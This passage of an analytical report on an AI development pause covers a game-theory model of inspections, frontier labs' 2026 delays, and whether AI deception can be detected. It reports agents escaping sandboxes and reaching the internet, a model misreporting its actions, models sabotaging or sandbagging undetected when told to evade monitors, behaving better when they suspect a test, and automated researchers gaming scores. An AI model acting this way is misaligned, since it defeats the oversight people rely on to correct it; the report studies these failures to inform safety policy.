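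Inspections that are fast enough when a pause begins can therefore become too slow later, even if they take no longer. Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover a secret project. That is fast enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so the inspectors would discover the project after it had overtaken the leader.

### What each country would pay to prevent cheating

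Gan next asks whether both countries would pay for inspections that were good enough. Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If one cheats successfully while the other keeps pausing, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. When inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts development, and both end up racing.

A party that cheats therefore gets 3.2 points if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. If it has a 32 per cent chance of failing, it gets 2.5 points on average, the same as if it had kept the agreement. Inspectors remove the incentive to cheat if they have at least that chance of catching it in time.

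If the follower's catch-up time halves, inspectors have half as long to find a secret project. To keep the chance at 32 per cent, they must find projects at twice the rate, which costs twice as much in the model. But neither country will spend more than 1.5 points on inspections, because that is all it gains from a mutual pause over a race.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of sufficient inspections | What remains of the 1.5-point gain |
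|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain from pausing runs out 18.9 months in, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than accept the burden of inspections.

If inspections cost half as much, countries would need only 3.45 months of warning and could cooperate until month 31.8. The model stops there because so little of the 36-month example pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up. If inspections cost twice as much, the countries would need 13.79 months of warning, but they have only 12 even on the first day, so they would never begin cooperating.

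The two countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check. Gan estimates that this would reduce the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, and applies the same reduction to the game's assumed risk, which falls from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent. A mutual pause is then worth 2.6 points. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will give up a little more to prevent it. They need 5.44 months of warning, and they have that much until month 25.5.

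Cooperation ends sooner if the leader responds slowly. If the leader needs two months to restart development after discovering cheating, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

### How much to trust the dates

The dates are far less precise than they look. Gan says that no evidence supports the values assigned to survival and strategic control in the game, and the cost of inspections is also invented. It is safer to conclude only that countries will have less and less time to respond to cheating if compute keeps growing and nothing else changes.

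Some of the model's assumptions make the agreement look better than it is. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that cares only about the average result, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so other countries might reasonably want better protection. By the same formula, a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat would mean a loss of about 5.2 points on the first day, over three times what either country would accept. The model also leaves out the danger that inspections would reveal military secrets, which could easily be a government's main objection to them.

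Gan may also overstate the reward for cheating by treating overtaking the paused leader as a decisive success. In the model, the leader is so much better at research that it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower's temporary lead therefore matters only if the follower can use it before the leader catches up.

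Cooperation also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be, and a higher danger doesn't always help. In Gan's game, when a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let a cheat win than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable immediately, but a pause is worth so little that cooperation fails almost at once. If governments believed that deception was solved, they would probably see their situation as closer to the second case.

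*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies competing companies instead of governments. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety improves at a steady rate below their top speed. If either firm keeps racing, AI will eventually outpace safety. The paper builds on Thomas Schelling's idea that rivals may restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding disaster. Such restraint could reduce the burden on inspectors, but only if both sides fear the disaster.

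### How far behind China is

Gan's six-month gap is close to the latest estimate for China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Chinese developers benefit from distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one's outputs. They can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, read researchers' blog posts, or steal secrets.

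This supports the idea that a halted leader would keep its lead for longer than the gap suggests. However, the follower's own research in Gan's main example is very weak, equivalent to what it could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. China is probably stronger. If diffusion supplies 61 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81, and the gap is still six months, cooperation lasts until month 8 instead of month 18.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Two such countries could not start an agreement at the assumed cost of inspections, though they could at half that cost.

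American chip restrictions may make a pause easier to keep now but harder to verify later. They have largely cut Chinese laboratories off from newer and more powerful chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Foreign data centres will also need an American licence to rent Chinese clients more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer that is behind takes longer to catch up with fewer chips, which gives inspectors more time. But the restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself. If China could make advanced chips without foreign machines or parts, other governments would lose much of their ability to control its supply.

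In Gan's model, halving the diffusion of ideas lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it by 1.3 months. Unfortunately, Plan A's transparent research would tend to increase diffusion.

### Whether a five-year pause could last

Plan A needs cooperation to last 60 months. Under Gan's main assumptions, cooperation would fail less than a third of the way through. With equal safety research, it would last longer but still fail before the halfway point. A longer commitment doesn't help by itself. When Gan doubled the proposed pause from 36 to 72 months in a version with slower AI progress, the last date for cooperation stayed at month 19.1.

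The comparison is rough because the model's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A's begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts. A short lead might be more valuable at that higher level, which would make cheating more tempting.

An agreement could last longer if it stopped compute from growing. In the model, cooperation ends at month 18.9 when compute doubles every six months and at month 10.9 when it doubles every three, so slower growth should extend cooperation further. The Scher draft's possible cap on chip production would slow growth, and a hardwired pause would eventually shrink the stock of training chips. A government that cheated in the fourth year might then have no more training chips than in the first, but it would have better algorithms unless the restrictions on research had worked.

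If compute kept growing, inspectors would have to detect violations faster each year. Gan suggests that the agreement set a deadline for detection that gets shorter as the pause goes on. In the main example, a deadline of just under 12 months would be enough at first, but after two years it would have to be less than six months.

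## What the delays of 2026 showed

Companies that build frontier models paused parts of their own work several times in 2026. They did so without a binding agreement or inspectors, so these delays are poor evidence of whether governments could detect violations of a pause. We can learn more from them about what companies lose by pausing, what work continues in the meantime, and how a company decides to restart.

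| Delay | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | Anthropic's other products | February to June |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Other research, smaller training runs, products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
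| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The October release | Further training of the same base model | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research, existing products | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, releases | General release of new frontier models | Existing products | Until its filters for misuse improve |
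| Anthropic, 14-day rule | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Safety, alignment and security research | 14 days per model |

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Two events led OpenAI to slow down in August. In July, its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model with such capabilities can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

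Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety rules, first published in 2023, required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. This is encouraging for plans that rely on thresholds, since a rule the company wrote years earlier did slow it down. But OpenAI also ran the tests and decided what the results meant.

After the July hack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. Staff then reviewed the affected jobs one by one, giving priority to safety and alignment research, and restarted those they judged secure. The company describes this process in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and reports that many jobs involving Astra were still waiting on 18 August.

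The direct costs were modest for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the model activity it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts guessed the investigation of the hack had used between $4 million and $15 million of compute, though nobody outside the company knows the full cost. The lost time probably mattered more, and OpenAI says the security work delayed its frontier research.

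OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, as JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. So the danger remained when the run resumed, and OpenAI went ahead because it thought its safeguards had improved.

About three weeks after that restart, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter that should have kept it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's procedure, as described in August, required staff who received the most serious kind of alert to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was of that kind, staff took much longer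 than the procedure allowed.

OpenAI then paused much more than one run. It spent the next 11 days repairing its systems and having teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

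That is a fairly low standard, because it allows a difficult route to remain, and a more capable model may find that route easy. The standard also depends on the monitors. Still, besides declaring the problem fixed, OpenAI tested its repairs by attacking them and disclosed some embarrassing results, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

OpenAI gave this account on 23 October, 22 days after the restart, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had promised to stay paused as long as OpenAI did could have lost three weeks by relying on such announcements.

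Outsiders examined OpenAI's systems in 2026, but at the wrong time to check this restart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators say they have not verified the fixes.

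### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release after its own tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which draws on the same interview, calls the problems systemic, though Jain's words suggest a narrower failure.

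The model was better than earlier ones at persevering with difficult tasks, which may have been part of the problem. OpenAI had described another persistent model in July. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for a way out. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up easily, so companies will keep training models to persist and will have to teach them which obstacles to respect.

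This delay had the most to do with honesty. OpenAI gave up a product launch because the model misreported its actions, even though Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 the same day, which shows that a leading company will sometimes do this despite competition. But testers could see this model misbehave, and OpenAI's willingness to withhold a model that fails its tests doesn't protect against a model that passes by deceiving the testers.

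The decision also did not stop development. OpenAI kept the base model and planned to give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. This plan was sensible if the fault lay in the later stages of training. It also carried some risk, because training against the failures that testers noticed could remove the dishonesty or teach the model to be dishonest in ways that are harder to notice.

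### Anthropic's delays

The Mythos delay may have set Anthropic back more than any other delay. Anthropic called the model too dangerous for the public and held it back for about four months. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Withholding a model from customers does little good if unauthorised users can reach it, and the blog also reports that a group did so on the day Anthropic announced Mythos.

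This is one reason Anthropic listed better protection of its model weights as a purpose of its November delay. The other purpose was to improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security and related projects. This reassignment may matter more than the dates, because a delay improves safety most when people use it for safety work.

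The delay will set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Amodei says in a footnote that continuing smaller-scale research will let the company recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. He still calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. A company could absorb a delay of that length once or twice, but not every few months.

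Anthropic also limited its own use of one frontier model until it had run more tests. The 14-day rule applies the same caution to every new model that advances the frontier, but only for research that would make later models more capable. If a new model doubled the pace of research, waiting two weeks to use it would delay research by one week. METR found a doubling that built up over a year, so a single new model probably adds less, and the delay is probably less than a week.

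Anthropic can also decide which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the rule. For example, engineers might use a new model to build a better monitor for software agents, and the same code might help them train more capable agents. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether the rule forbids such work, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or keep a public record of which jobs used the model.

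### Whether anyone could audit the dates

Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the pretraining delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. A company whose chips arrived late or engineers fell behind schedule could describe the delay as a safety measure, and nobody could contradict it.

There is some evidence that this delay was real. Anthropic said in its prospectus, which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. A company that lies in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, so the blog Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. However, the threat of a lawsuit only discourages false statements. It doesn't let outsiders check whether a statement is true.

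Evaluators could gather better evidence with existing technology. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, measuring how fast its models were improving. Evaluators with similar access could compare the training plans from before and after a delay and check how the chips were used. But Anthropic would have to let them report their findings, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

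### What rivals and investors did

Google did not slow down. It released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. The releases show that a rival was moving quickly when Anthropic chose to wait, but not that Google took advantage of the delay, since it must have begun work on these models well before then. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

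Anthropic, too, kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delays have so far affected models that customers had not seen, and such delays are easier for a company to bear.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Investors had also been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for five weeks. The rise suggests only that a six-week delay does not frighten shareholders, and gives little idea of how they would react to a two-year one.

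### When competitors agree to slow down

Each of these companies acted alone, which competition law allows, but an agreement between them could be illegal. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit what companies produce.

Suppose two laboratories agreed to delay their next models for six months. Each would save the cost of a training run without losing customers to the other, and customers would keep paying for older models. A cartel would want the same thing. The laboratories might sincerely be worried about safety, but a judge would find that hard to tell, and it might not help them anyway. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, supposedly to prevent dangerous construction. The Court said that if competition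 was harmful, the engineers should take that argument to Congress.

The law therefore makes some of the more sensible plans risky. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer whose model failed a set of safety evaluations would pause certain work on it and notify its competitors, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they met certain safety thresholds. This would stop a rival from rushing into the same danger, but companies would be stopping work because a competitor told them to.

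Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by agreeing on how to test models and leaving each developer to decide when to train or release them. Each company could also promise separately to stop if an independent evaluator found a particular danger. Companies can usually lobby together legally for a law, even one that would restrict competition. If Congress ordered every developer to slow down, they would not need an agreement among themselves. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to the voluntary standards that Amodei wants companies to adopt first, but hardly any obstacle to a treaty that governments enforce through their own laws. Exempting companies from American law alone would leave them open to challenge elsewhere, including in the European Union, which has a similar rule.

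### What governments did

In June, the US government stopped two frontier models much more abruptly than any company had. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that the White House imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5.23 on a Friday afternoon, which shut both down. The administration said it was responding to a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. Users could ask Fable to fix a program, see which flaw it repaired and work out how to attack programs that still had the flaw.

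The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed this. Mowshowitz thinks the demand was impossible to meet, because a model that is good at writing secure code has to recognise insecure code. He wrote on the seventh day of the shutdown. By November, Anthropic was selling newer versions of both models.

The government needed no new law or long negotiation to take a frontier model away from its users. But if Mowshowitz is right, it chose a poor condition for relaxing the controls. If nobody can meet a condition, officials under pressure may have to drop it without learning whether the model is safe. The controls also restricted the use of finished models, whereas a pause would have to stop the training of new ones.

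The federal government has mostly preferred checking models to delaying them. The Trump administration has promoted outside evaluation as a way to make progress safely without slowing down. OpenAI told the White House about its plans to delay Astra, but an official described this as voluntary. A Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on attacks by AI agents for the week after the September incident. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models unless outsiders had verified their safety.

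Bills in Congress differ widely in how much they would let the government stop. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently. A much narrower draft, which Anthropic promoted for part of the autumn, would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. According to Tech Trenches, the department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, but six weeks later Amodei argued in an essay for letting states go further.

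The requirement of imminent risk would make this power nearly useless against deception. If officials suspected that a model was hiding its aims, they couldn't show that it was about to act, because they couldn't predict when it would have the opportunity it was waiting for. A rule requiring the developer to show that its safeguards were adequate would handle this case better.

Other bills would slow China. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as the three that Amodei supports. The Chip Security Act, as senators introduced it in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. It is meant to catch smuggling, but the same technology could help inspectors under an international agreement.

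Stronger measures may soon gain political support. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. Talks between the United States and China have not yet produced any limit on AI development.

### From a company's delay to a treaty

The delays weaken one practical objection to a pause, that frontier development has too much momentum to interrupt. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days, then resumed it. Anthropic postponed the most expensive stage of its next model while preparing for the largest stock-market listing on record. A large company can evidently halt a training run at short notice and survive.

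Plan A's five-year pause would last more than 40 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, and its effects would be different. During a short delay, researchers can run smaller experiments and engineers can catch up on security. After a few years, companies would have to find other uses for much of their hardware and staff, and investors who had paid for rapid growth might want the pause to end whether or not ending it was safe.

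The companies also had fairly clear tasks during the delays, such as closing a route to the internet or protecting weights from thieves. OpenAI could test its repairs by attacking them. People who want a halt until superintelligence is safe have no comparable list of repairs, and nobody can test the safeguards for a system that does not exist. The companies' restarts are therefore unsurprising and give little evidence about whether governments could find a good moment to end a longer pause.

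Google's behaviour fits two opposing views about a treaty. Supporters can say that a rival was bound to keep going when nothing obliged it to stop, which is why governments need binding rules, while people who think a pause is impossible can say that it shows how strong the temptation to continue would be. Deciding between these views would require seeing how rivals respond to an enforceable offer to stop together, and nobody made one in 2026.

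All of these delays also took place in one country, whose courts and regulators can reach the companies involved. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's Plan A puts international coordination first. An American law could require laboratories to show evaluators their training schedules, report restarts immediately and get outside approval before resuming. Inspectors would then gain experience with companies that must obey the law before trying to check a foreign government that could expel them.

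## Whether anyone could tell that deception is solved

An outsider who had to approve a restart would want to know whether the new model was hiding its aims. Developers could show how it behaved in tests, how training had changed its behaviour, what it wrote while reasoning and what they found when they examined its internals. Researchers have improved all four kinds of evidence since 2023, but the evidence doesn't yet justify calling deception solved.

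### How a model behaves in tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, describes an unusually large set of tests. A second AI model, the investigator, tried to draw out bad behaviour by playing the part of users, writing instructions and setting up computers for Opus 5 to work on. It ran about 1,600 scenarios, most of them written by people, twice each. A third model scored the results on several dozen measures, such as whether Opus 5 deceived the user or tried to preserve itself. In 163 scenarios, the investigator started from real work sessions that offered a particularly good chance to undermine Anthropic's safety work.

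Opus 5 did better than Anthropic's earlier models on most of these measures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better still, in a version of the audit that added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. However, Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on which scenarios the testers chose. An official could use them to tell whether a new model is better than the last one, but not whether it is good enough.

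The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests on Opus 5. In one, it gave the model a record that made it appear to have begun sabotaging safety research, then checked whether it would continue. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples, about 0.1 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Without such a record, Opus 5 did not sabotage the research.

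These are good results, but even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures. If a model never fails in 1,500 independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent sure that it fails less than once in 500 trials. A company may run the same model millions of times, and a scheming model might need only one good opportunity.

That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time when the institute asked it to tell real work sessions from artificial copies. Opus 4.7 was right 72 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Without being asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in under 10 per cent of samples, but the institute warns that a model may notice a test and act on it without mentioning it. The institute therefore says it can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in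 ordinary use.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness matters most if it changes what a model does. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* that Anthropic saw signs of this in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its tests and generally behaved "unusually well" afterwards.

Newer models recognise tests more often. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10.

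The same post criticizes Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. That effect matters more than how often the model notices a test. A model that notices only a few tests but behaves much better in them could badly mislead testers, while one that notices every test but acts the same regardless would not.

Some of Anthropic's other figures help a little. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened test environment and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. The table compares how often each model used files or passwords from outside the environment with how often test awareness shaped its choices in the separate behavioural audit.

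| Model | Used something from outside | Awareness shaped a choice in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Suspicion that it was being tested probably doesn't explain most of Mythos 5.2's improvement. Opus 5.5 broke out almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, yet its test-awareness score was practically the same as that of Mythos 5.1, which broke out over six times as often. Awareness could still be the main explanation if it affected the models very differently or was much more common in the break-out tasks than in the audit. Researchers could check by giving a model matched pairs of tasks, one of which looks like a test, and comparing what it does.

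### What a pass is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is a schemer. They give it a test that 95 per cent of honest models and 40 per cent of schemers pass. (Honest models occasionally fail by mistake.) Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be schemers, of which 80 would pass. Of the 800 honest models, 760 would pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is a schemer is therefore 80 out of 840, or 9.5 per cent.

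Now suppose that schemers often recognise the test, so 80 per cent of them pass. Then 160 of the 920 models that pass are schemers, and the chance that a passing model is a schemer is 17.4 per cent. The officials began at 20 per cent, so they have learned very little, even though the model passed as before.

A failure is more informative than a pass. In the original example, 120 schemers and 40 honest models fail, so a model that fails has a 75 per cent chance of being a schemer. Tests are better at exposing a schemer than at clearing an honest model. They exposed dishonesty in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled.

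Repeating a weak test may add little, because a schemer that recognises one test will probably recognise others built in the same way. If each test gave a schemer an independent 40 per cent chance of passing, few schemers would pass a long series of them. In the extreme case, the same 40 per cent of schemers pass every time and the rest always fail, so repeating the test catches no additional schemers.

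| Tests passed in a row | Chance of a schemer if each test is a fresh chance | Chance of a schemer if the same 40% always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 14.3% |

In the last column, the first test catches every schemer that this kind of test can catch. Further passes slightly increase suspicion, because an honest model would probably have made a mistake by now, while the remaining schemers never do. Real tests fall somewhere between the two columns, so a thousand similar scenarios may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

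People who agree about how reliable a test is can also still disagree about whether the model is scheming after one good result. In the original example, someone who began with a 50 per cent chance of scheming would still be at about 30 per cent after a pass, while someone who began at 2 per cent would be below 1 per cent.

The share of schemers that would pass is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has a set of models that learned to scheme by accident to test. Researchers can deliberately train models to scheme, but those may be easier to catch.

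### Training a model not to deceive

Developers who find deception can try to train it away. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that analyses AI risks, reported trying to train scheming out of OpenAI's models. Tangermann writes that the attempt backfired, "simply teaching the model to scheme more carefully and covertly". His article gives no rates of scheming before and after the training, so it is safer to read this as a description of how such training can fail than as a measured result.

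Suppose testers see a model take secret, forbidden actions in 10 per cent of their scenarios, and training reduces this to 1 per cent. The lower figure alone doesn't show whether the model has lost the inclination or only learned which scenarios lead to correction. To find out, researchers need other evidence, such as results from scenarios the model doesn't recognise or a reliable reading of what it represents internally.

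Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report much more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as a team of five automated researchers to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For up to 48 hours, each researcher repeatedly read earlier work, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one powerful chip and shared the result with the others.

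The researchers measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. If training raised a model from 60 per cent to 80, it closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results across three to five public tests, so a method that left any test unimproved scored zero. This made it harder to succeed with a trick that worked on only one test.

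The best method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's results on another test that the automated researchers had not seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures the people worked on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was rather unfair, because the people could not test and revise their ideas.

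AI cannot yet solve deception in the sense that matters for a pause. The study counted a model as deceptive if it said something it knew to be false when someone put pressure on it. That fault is worth fixing, but a model could stop lying under pressure and still hide a long-term aim. The experiment also used a model with only about two billion parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions.

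A smaller experiment in the same paper was closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples. Any method that made the model noticeably more aware of tests was rejected, a precaution other studies could copy.

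All this depends on having a good test. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that automated researchers have no measure to improve when a failure is new or too rare to measure. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through the large amount of further training on other tasks that a frontier model normally gets.

The automated researchers were not always honest either. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none produced a method that the paper reports. The figure excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues point out that these systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

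### Reading what a model writes while it reasons

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals dishonesty that nobody would detect from its answer alone. In one training exercise, Opus 5 had to solve a puzzle about folding a cube. Its reasoning shows that it guessed B because B seemed typical for such puzzles, but it told the user that it had compared the diagonals on the faces and that only B fitted.

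To look for such cases, Anthropic used AI to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last part of Opus 5's training. It found no clear evidence of unexpected, coherent goals. The most worrying pattern was confident answers that the model's own reasoning did not support.

A model's written reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence about deception, because a complicated plan is hard to carry out without writing some of it down. But the evidence is only as good as the connection between what the model writes and what it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published in September 2026, reports two findings about GPT-6 Astra that are hard to interpret together.

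Astra seems better aligned than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

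Suppose an old model misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor catches 80 of them. The monitor then flags a new model 40 times. If it still catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour, the new model misbehaved 50 times, half as often as the old one. If it now catches only 40 per cent, the new model misbehaved 100 times, as often as the old one, and has only become better at avoiding notice. To interpret Astra's lower number of flags, people need to know how much the monitor's catch rate fell on these tasks.

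The actual case is probably better than the second of these. Some misbehaviour is visible in a model's actions, whatever it writes, and OpenAI's other alignment tests improved too. Astra evaded mostly when OpenAI told it to, which shows that it can evade but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, a test for scheming has to work on a model that is trying to defeat it, and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

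Design choices made for reasons other than safety may make the problem worse. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki and several OpenAI colleagues contributed to a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent, since other companies might take the design further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If developers don't agree on one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to use a less efficient design than its rivals.

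### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal activity could avoid this problem, because it doesn't rely on the model to describe itself. Anthropic uses a tool called a natural language autoencoder to translate the activity behind each token into a short description in English.

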